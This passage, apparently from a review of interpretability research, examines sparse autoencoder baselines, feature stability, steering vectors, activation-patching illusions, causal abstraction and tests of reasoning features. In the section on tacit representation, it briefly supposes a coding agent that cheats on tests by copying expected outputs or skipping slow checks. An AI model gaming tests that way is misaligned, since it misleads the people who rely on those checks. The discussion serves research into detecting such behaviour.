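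Korznikov and colleagues report that their baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. However, no single baseline achieved both scores. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but edited poorly, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing but 0.66 on probing. The study's own significance tests, which cover three layers in two models, favour the trained SAEs in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

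The editing scores should also be compared with 0.5. They average how often the target attribute changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is barely better than that. At the other two layers tested, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the near-ties there are little evidence about the quality of the baselines.

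The soft-frozen decoder comes closest overall of the baselines, but it is less random than its name suggests. At the minimum allowed cosine of 0.8 with its starting point, a direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so this limit leaves plenty of room for learning. Raising the minimum to 0.95 reduces the 0.6 to 0.31. With that change, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64, which supports the team's view that these scores are not very sensitive to the directions.

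In the frozen-decoder case, the decoder directions are random and fixed, but the encoder can still learn. Label and probing scores depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. A feature can therefore have a good label and detect its concept well even though its decoder direction is random. Good scores support the claim that the concept is readable, but they don't show whether the model represents it along that direction.

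### Models that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary SAEs on randomised Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance as the originals. In another, they kept only the trained vectors for the input and output tokens. A third used Pythia's weights from before training. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so no token had a stable representation.

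They had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The control is useful because Chen found that a scorer can pass some fuzzing tests without reading the label. A scorer that relied on such shortcuts should have done well on the control too.

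The overlap probably occurs because even an untrained network turns the same word into similar activations each time. An SAE can therefore find features for individual words, which are easy to label. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones.

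Heap and colleagues allow that SAEs may learn more from trained models than from random ones. The gap in label scores was wider in the smaller Pythia models, and they cite an earlier study in which SAEs extracted much more structure from a trained chess-playing model than from a random one. Their results suggest repeating the search on an untrained copy of the model as a simple control for any link. A feature for the word "Portuguese" would probably turn up there too. A feature that is active on Portuguese sentences with quite different words, but inactive on Spanish ones, would be much better evidence of something the model had learned.

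### When the same features should recur

Peng and colleagues argue that all this variation is compatible with a model having one correct set of features, which they call atoms. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ out of $M$ atoms, that the atoms' directions are sufficiently distinct, and that every combination of $K$ atoms occurs with freely varying strengths. Under these assumptions, they prove that the correct dictionary is unique among efficient ones. A dictionary of any size that reconstructs every activation exactly must use at least $K$ features for some activations. If such a dictionary is the same size as the correct one but different from it, it must use more than $K$ for some activations, and if it is smaller, at least $2K$.

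This theorem doesn't apply to the coloured shapes because their strengths never vary. If an input could have "blue" at strength 2 and "square" at strength 1, its activation would be $2b + s$, which no multiple of $b + s$ can equal. The nine-feature dictionary would then fail, and the six original features would be needed again.

Actual SAEs are probably too small to hold every atom. Peng and colleagues prove a weaker result for such SAEs, which they call the recovery principle. A well-trained SAE with $m$ features recovers every atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the $m$ most common. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common atom is proportional to $1/i^{1.5}$, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows as the cube root of $m$, so doubling that number takes a dictionary eight times as large. In simulations, SAEs recovered many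 more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

The theory predicts that common features persist as dictionaries grow. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which represent a whole text as one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70 per cent of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE, with a cosine of at least 0.7. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions, whereas the principal components of the same collections shared at most 15 per cent, and usually about 1 per cent.

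These figures are higher than most of those from Paulo and Belrose, but the tests differ. Peng and colleagues matched only decoder directions, started from a small dictionary, and did not look at activations inside a text generator. Their results are good evidence that some features are stable, and more common features were more likely to be stable. The evidence of stability is therefore weakest for rare concepts, which may include the misbehaviour that safety researchers look for.

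Their SAEs also show that a link can improve with width. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, one feature responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. It was roughly a combination of several features in the largest dictionary, which had separate features for the films and the electrical devices.

Researchers can also try to make SAEs more stable. Paulo and Belrose cite Marks and others (2024), who improved TopK SAEs by training two with different seeds and forcing them to align. A related problem is that a feature may disappear when someone rewords the text. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with paraphrases. Raising the number of active features from 32 to 128 cut the chance that a rare feature stayed active from 0.645 to 0.497, while the width of the dictionary made little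 difference. Rare features often only just make it into the top $K$, so a small change in wording can push them out. Training the SAE to keep them ranked above competing features on the paraphrase raised their chance of staying active by 8.8 percentage points, with little loss of reconstruction quality.

### From one model to another

Researchers can compare features from two dictionaries for the same layer by the cosine between their directions, because both dictionaries describe the same space. Separately trained models do not share axes, and their activations may have different numbers of entries, so cosines between their features are meaningless or undefined. To compare features across models, researchers can measure how strongly each responds to the same texts, for instance by correlating the strengths.

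A high correlation can still hide a difference in meaning. Suppose that a feature in one model is active on the 10 Portuguese texts in a set of 1,000, and that a feature in another model is active on those 10 and on 10 Spanish ones. The correlation between them is

$$\frac{0.01 - 0.01 \times 0.02}{\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.02 \times 0.98}} \approx 0.70$$

This would barely pass a threshold of 0.7, although the second feature does not represent Portuguese. Hard negatives therefore matter as much for matching features between models as for finding them.

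Chat models are an intermediate case. They start from the weights of a base model, so at first the two share their axes, and a researcher can run the base model's SAE directly on the chat model. Chat training may still move a concept's direction or change how later layers respond to it. Before relying on an old link, it makes sense to check that the SAE still reconstructs the activations well and to repeat the tests with hard negatives and steering. The same applies when a developer makes a new version of a model by training the old one further, but a version trained from scratch is effectively a different model.

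Evidence from different model families suggests that broad structure carries over better than individual features or vectors. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lan and others in which the spaces spanned by SAE features were similar across language models, though a given feature in one model may still have no counterpart in another. In the emotion studies, an axis for valence appeared in Claude, Apertus and Gemma, while the match for arousal depended heavily on the stories used. Steering effects seem to carry over less well. Jørgensen and Hansen's method for choosing features worked on Gemma-2-9B but failed on Llama-3.1-8B. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found features with similar labels about AI disclaimers in Qwen and Gemma, but steering with them changed the models' voices differently.

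### Different steering vectors with the same effect

A steering vector does not need a dictionary, but behaviour may not determine it uniquely either. For a small push, adding $v$ changes a behaviour score by about $g \cdot v$, where $g$ is the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. Adding anything perpendicular to $g$ leaves this change the same, and in a space of 4,096 dimensions there are 4,095 perpendicular dimensions to choose from. Let $\hat g$ be the gradient scaled to length 1 and $u$ a perpendicular direction of length 1, and compare

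$$v_1 = 0.5\,\hat g + 0.87\,u, \qquad v_2 = 0.5\,\hat g - 0.87\,u$$

Both vectors have a length of about 1 and raise the score equally, but their cosine is $0.25 - 0.75 = -0.5$, so they point in largely opposite directions. Xie's experiment on lowercase answers may be a real example of vectors that have the same effect but point in different directions. Two different SAE features and a mean difference each produced lowercase text more than 91 per cent of the time, but the comparison did not include the angles between the vectors.

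Measuring more behaviours, including performance on unrelated tasks, helps to identify the vector, because $v_1$ and $v_2$ will have different side effects if later layers respond to $u$. A researcher could instead look for the shortest vector that achieves a given effect, which in this approximation is unique and parallel to $g$. But $g$ captures only the later layers' sensitivity, and the model may never write anything along that direction when it processes the concept.

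## What a link shows about how the model computes

To say that a model uses a concept, researchers need evidence that, without any intervention, the model represents the concept along a particular direction and the later layers produce a different output because of it. Showing that the direction detects the concept and that adding it changes the output is not enough, because the two tests can succeed due to different parts of the same vector.

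### A direction that detects and steers but is never used

Suppose that an activation has just two components, $h = (x, y)$. The first is 1 on texts that show the concept and 0 on all others, but the later layers ignore it. The second is 0 on all ordinary text, but the later layers do read it and add $2y$ to the score of some next word. Now take the diagonal direction:

$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1,\ 1) \approx (0.71,\ 0.71)$$

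The projection on $v$ is 0.71 for every text that shows the concept and 0 for every other text, so $v$ has an AUROC of 1. Adding $v$ raises the second component by 0.71 and the word's score by 1.41, so $v$ also steers the model. But on ordinary text, the word's score does not depend on the concept.

Other interventions do not expose the problem. The table shows the AUROC of each direction and how much three interventions change the word's score:

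| | First component | Second component | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Adding the direction at strength 1 | 0 | +2 | +1.41 |
| Removing it from a concept text | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Copying its value from a concept text into another text | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Removing $v$ changes a concept text's activation from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), which lowers the score. Other texts' activations have no component along $v$, so removing it changes nothing. We would expect the same results if the model did use the concept. A matched random control would not distinguish the two cases either, because in a space with thousands of dimensions few random directions would move the second component this much.

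Two checks do reveal it. One is to copy the whole activation, not just the part along $v$, from a concept text into another text. The activation becomes (1, 0) and the score stays the same. The other is to delete from $v$ the part that later layers ignore and repeat the tests with what remains, the second component. It still steers, but it no longer detects anything.

The same network can also be described in terms of $p_1$, the projection on $v$, and $p_2$, the projection on the other diagonal, $(0.71, -0.71)$. The score then rises by $1.41\,(p_1 - p_2)$, so the later layers use the concept twice, with opposite signs, and the two contributions cancel. Whether $v$ counts as "used" therefore depends on the choice of axes, but copying the whole activation has zero effect under either description.

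### The subspace-patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can happen in practice with replacement interventions, which they call activation patching. They call a direction "causally disconnected" if changing it never affects the output, and "dormant" if it could affect the output but hardly varies on real inputs. The sum of a disconnected and a dormant direction can look like the location of a concept.

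Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is $x$ again. The signal seems to travel through the third number. But suppose one runs the network on 1 and copies in the value along the diagonal of the first two numbers from a run on 5:

$$(1,\ 0,\ 1) \rightarrow (3,\ 2,\ 1), \qquad 2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$$

The output is what it would be for an input of 5, although the third number has not changed.

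Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Earlier work had traced how the model signals whether the repeated name came first or second, and had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. They trained one direction in that MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after the layer, so that copying activations along either direction would reverse the signal. They then measured the percentage by which copying reduced the log-odds of the right name over the wrong one. At 100 per cent the two names are equally likely, and above that the wrong name is more likely.

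| What they copied | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual-stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The trained residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Copying everything in the MLP slightly strengthened the right answer, whereas copying a single direction removed almost half the preference for it. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect. The MLP maps 3,072 hidden numbers to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 hidden dimensions are disconnected from its output. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion, which is reassuring for most of the links that researchers have reported. They also show that copying along one direction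 is roughly equivalent to a small edit of the model's weights, which may explain why others could edit a fact in layers that did not seem to store it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as ordinary facts about representations that are spread over many neurons. They applied the deletion test to the third number in the toy network, the one that is supposed to be faithful. Its direction splits into a part the output ignores and a remainder:

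$$(0,\ 0,\ 1) = (0,\ -0.4,\ 0.8) + (0,\ 0.4,\ 0.2)$$

Copying along the remainder moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the faithful direction too.

The output is 1.8 only if the remainder is left at its shortened length. The patching formula assumes a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length gives an output of 5. The test still fails, because the supposedly illusory diagonal then also gives 5. Without rescaling, the diagonal gives 2.6 and looks more faithful than the third number. The toy network has a single output, so only one direction in its hidden space matters, and the remainder of any vector lies along that direction. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this network, since rotating the axes can put the diagonal in the place of the third number.

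The case therefore depends on GPT-2, where Wu and colleagues object to the measure because it would count a drop in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 as removing half the preference, even though the answer stays the same. They consider flipping 4.2 per cent of answers a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that models often spread a signal over several components, and three components with effects of this size would together flip the answer.

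The two groups largely agree about where GPT-2 holds the information. Wu and colleagues trained their own directions and flipped about 70 per cent of answers by intervening in the residual stream, but only 4 per cent by intervening in the MLP. The groups disagree about how to describe a direction whose effect appears only when an intervention separates it from the rest of the activation. The MLP could contain two real signals that cancel each other, as in the second description of the two-component example. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because their results suggest that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

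### Hypothesised algorithms and swaps

Causal abstraction is a more systematic way to test claims about use. Researchers write down an algorithm that might explain the model's behaviour, map each of its variables to part of the activations, and swap those parts between inputs. If the algorithm is a good description, each swap should change the model's answer as the algorithm predicts.

A standard example asks whether two pairs of items match in the same way: the answer is "yes" if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. One candidate algorithm first works out whether the left pair is equal, does the same for the right pair, and then compares the two results. Take these two inputs:

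| Input | Left pair equal | Right pair equal | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A, B C | yes | no | no |
| D E, F F | no | yes | no |
| First input with the second's left variable | no | no | yes |

The algorithm predicts that transplanting the left variable will produce "yes", an answer that neither input gives by itself. Steering rarely makes so specific a prediction. The swap also uses a value that the model itself produced on a real input, rather than an arbitrary strength. With $P$ as the projection onto the subspace that supposedly holds the variable, the operation is

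$$h \leftarrow h_{\text{base}} + P\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

Distributed alignment search, the method behind the trained directions in GPT-2, finds $P$ by gradient descent. It adjusts the subspace until swaps make the model give the algorithm's answers. Researchers then measure how often swaps do this on new pairs, a score called interchange intervention accuracy.

The algorithm must also match the model's behaviour without any swaps. This requirement rules out the diagonal in the two-component example, because an algorithm in which the concept raises the word's score would predict a difference in that score between ordinary texts, and the model shows no such difference. It does not rule out the diagonal in Makelov and colleagues' toy network, where the output does depend on the input.

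### Maps that can fit any algorithm

The general definition of causal abstraction does not limit how complicated the map from variables to activations may be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without such a limit, and under certain assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. Passing the test therefore doesn't show which of these algorithms the network uses. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, at every layer, each possible output can be produced by some activation.

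If every input produces a distinct activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input from the activation and compute the algorithm's variables itself. After a swap, it can set the activation to one that makes the remaining layers give the desired answer. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to produce a different activation for each input and be able to reach each desired output.

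Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. For the name task, the algorithm's one variable recorded the order of the names. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In models with random weights, swaps through a nonlinear map matched the algorithm 100 per cent of the time. They could also align the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the start of training. Linear maps scored almost perfectly only once the model had finished training.

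Most links between concepts and models use directions or flat subspaces, so they already meet the most common restriction, to linear maps, and the theorem does not apply to them directly. But this restriction assumes that models store information linearly, and curved representations may violate that assumption. The restriction also leaves some false positives. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that training the map can add something the model lacked.

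Another safeguard is to test the map on material it was not trained on. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. Researchers can also report how accuracy changes with the map's complexity, or repeat the search on a model with random weights. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh accuracy against complexity and recommend deciding case by case. In practice, a linear map that works on new names and fails on a random model would be fairly good evidence.

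### In-context learning and function vectors

In 2023, Todd and colleagues found the best-known internal counterpart of in-context learning by replacing activations rather than by searching for texts about the subject. They gave models prompts with several examples of a simple task, such as pairing words with their opposites, and recorded the average output of each attention head, a component that copies information between tokens. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts so that the examples no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the intact prompts.

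A small set of attention heads did the most to restore the right answer. Todd and colleagues added up these heads' average outputs and called the sum a function vector. When they added it to the model's activations on a prompt without examples, the model often carried out the task anyway. Hendel and colleagues reported similar "task vectors" the same year.

The vector's effect depends on the rest of the prompt. The vector for opposites, for example, should lead from "hot" to "cold" and from "big" to "small", so it need not favour any particular word on average. In this respect it resembles the copying features that Hoang and colleagues removed. Someone who describes directions only by the words they promote could easily overlook such a vector.

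The experiment avoids the problem of dormant directions fairly well, because Todd and colleagues replaced each head's whole output with its average output on real prompts. But restoring a missing signal shows only that these heads can supply the task. The model may not rely on them when the examples are intact. In 2025, Yin and Steinhardt tested this by disabling either the function-vector heads or induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Many researchers had considered induction heads the main mechanism of in-context learning. Disabling the function-vector heads hurt in-context learning more, especially in larger models. Many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

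Disabling a head removes all of its output, so the result is better evidence about the heads than about the vector. A stricter test would treat the task as a variable in an algorithm and change its value. If the vector represents the task, the model should start to translate when researchers replace the vector for opposites with the one for translation in a prompt full of opposites. Even if this worked on word pairs, the same mechanism might not handle longer tasks.

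This research links "the task that these examples show" to a family of vectors, one for each task. A shared set of attention heads produces them. Because each task has its own vector, the research does not identify a direction for in-context learning as a whole.

### Step-by-step reasoning and its cue words

Research on step-by-step reasoning has relied more on SAE features. In 2025, Galichin and colleagues introduced ReasonScore to find features that respond selectively to a list of words typical of reasoning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) credits ReasonScore with finding features for uncertainty, exploration and reflection in models like DeepSeek-R1, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering. The paper calls this direct evidence that features can expose reasoning mechanisms. Other groups chose features that were more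 active on worked solutions than on direct answers, and steering with such features made the reasoning longer and the model more confident.

Worked solutions also contain more words like "wait", "but" and "therefore", so a feature for one of these words would pass the same comparison. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they took the 100 features that differed most between texts with and without reasoning. They found the words that most strongly activated each feature, then inserted a few of those words into texts without reasoning. They measured the effect with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation.

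Depending on the combination, 45 to 90 per cent of the features responded to the inserted words. For the remaining features, a language model wrote texts that contained no reasoning but activated the feature, and paraphrased real reasoning so that the feature no longer activated. No feature passed all the tests. In a small experiment, steering changed benchmark results only minimally.

Ma and colleagues explain with a simplified model why SAEs might prefer cue words. Suppose that reasoning text always contains one fixed cue direction at strength 1, plus equally strong variation that is spread evenly over 100 other directions, because there are many ways to word the same argument. Each of the 100 then has a typical strength of only 0.1. With an L1 penalty of $\lambda = 0.4$ and a dictionary of perpendicular directions, the best code lowers every strength by 0.2 and sets anything smaller to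 zero. The cue keeps a strength of 0.8, or 64 per cent of its squared length. By Ma and colleagues' formula, the varied part keeps at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u} \approx 5.4\%, \qquad u = \frac{0.4 \times \sqrt{100}}{2} = 2$$

An SAE could therefore lose nearly all of the reasoning even if its dictionary had every direction it needed. This result assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If the language model wrote a fixed signal whenever it reconsidered a step, the SAE would keep that signal as easily as it keeps the cue. Ma and colleagues present the theoretical model as motivation for their experiments, not as evidence about real SAEs.

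Their threshold for a response to inserted words is also fairly easy to reach. They count a feature as token-driven if any of several ways of inserting words gives a $d$ of at least 0.8. Suppose a feature averages 10 on reasoning and 0.5 on ordinary text, where its standard deviation is 1. Inserting words that raise the ordinary-text average to 1.5 gives a $d$ of about 1, although the feature is still far below its level on reasoning. The result shows that cue words affect these features, but not that they explain most of the features' activity.

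Ma and colleagues' three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature all concern when the feature is active, so a feature could meet them all and have no effect on later layers. A feature that responds only to "wait" might also take part in reasoning, if writing the word leads the model to check its previous step. To test this, researchers could take two solutions that are identical except for an error in one, swap the feature's value between them, and see whether the model goes back to correct the faulty step. This would be more informative than finding that the text got longer.

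Even when a model clearly uses a feature or neuron, it may be unclear which concept that feature or neuron represents. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a neuron that makes a translation model choose the masculine Spanish article for "the doctor". If every doctor in the data is male and every male person is a doctor, the neuron could represent either the profession or the gender. Intervening on the neuron cannot show which, because the effect would be the same in both cases. Testing the model on a sentence about a male nurse could distinguish them. The distinction matters because only a neuron for the profession would indicate bias.

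### Whether every concept has a feature

If no feature passes the tests for reasoning, the search may have missed it, or no such feature may exist. The strong feature hypothesis implies that one should exist for anything the model represents. It holds that models represent everything as directions in their activations, and that each of these directions has a meaning people can understand. If both claims were true, a complete catalogue of features would describe everything a model does, and researchers could make a model safe by checking the catalogue for dangerous entries. The weak version is only that many concepts have directions. There is good evidence for it, but finding many such directions does not show that models represent everything this way.

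One objection is that some directions may have no meaning outside the computation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but that counter doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. A model could have similar variables, and someone who labels them by reading only the texts that activate them would probably find no pattern.

Another objection is that citing a feature postpones the explanation. Saying that a model recognises Portuguese with its Portuguese feature leaves open how the earlier layers compute the feature's strength. They might detect a few distinctive letters or depend on grammar. If every feature were explained by another meaningful feature, the explanation would never end, so at some point a process that contains no representation of Portuguese has to produce one.

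The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued more generally that a system can behave as if it had a belief or rule that it does not store anywhere, which is known as tacit representation. In his example from the 1970s, the designer of a chess program criticised a rival program by saying that it thinks it should get its queen out early. The description is accurate and helps predict the program's moves, but no line of code states the preference, which results from many rules working together. A coding agent might likewise cheat on tests because of many separate habits, such as copying expected outputs or skipping slow checks. People could reasonably call this reward hacking, but a search for a reward-hacking direction would find no direction that drives the behaviour.

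This possibility counts against relying on a complete catalogue of features, but not against looking for them. Even a chess program that chooses its move by searching thousands of positions has a variable for the chosen move. The practical argument for looking for such variables is that knowing which ones a model uses helps predict its behaviour, particularly in unfamiliar situations. Huang, Tao and colleagues tested this claim in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), using Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. They tried to predict whether the model's answer was right, first on familiar questions and then after changes that should not matter, such as typos, rephrased templates or another language.

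Their main method uses swaps. For each task, they first located a subspace for a variable in the algorithm that the model seems to follow, for instance the position of the repeated name. To judge a new answer, they copied the variable's value from the new question into several questions that the model had already answered correctly. If the model had computed the variable properly, these questions should now get the answers that the algorithm predicts. Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's own confidence and with a linear probe trained to detect wrong answers from the last token of the prompt. The AUROCs for two of the tasks were:

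| Task | Confidence | Probe | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, familiar questions | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Names, another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| City facts, familiar questions | 0.796 | 0.895 | 0.924 |
| City facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.693 | 0.858 | 0.931 |

Swaps gave the best predictions in 8 of the 10 changed settings and improved the average AUROC by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. But on an instruction-following task with longer prompts, one version of the confidence score reached 0.931, compared with 0.860 for swaps.

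The comparison with confidence doesn't isolate the effect of location, because swaps also require extra runs of the model and knowledge of the algorithm. The probes allow a cleaner comparison, because Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on different parts of the activations. Averaged over the ten changed settings, probes on the causal variables had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.71 for the last token of the prompt and 0.68 for background parts of the activation. The probes on causal variables did better than those on background parts in seven settings and worse in three, most clearly when the name task used rephrased templates (0.665 against 0.749). So location seems to matter, but it accounts for only some of the advantage of swaps.

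These results support the weak hypothesis rather than the strong one. The advantage was largest on tasks with a simple algorithm that researchers already knew. On multiple-choice questions from many subjects, where the only known structure is the choice among options, swaps did no better than confidence on familiar questions (0.785 against 0.810). The model may rely on tacit knowledge for these questions, or it may have variables that nobody has identified. Causal importance also does not guarantee good prediction. Some subspaces in early layers passed the swap test almost perfectly but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly even when its final answer is wrong.
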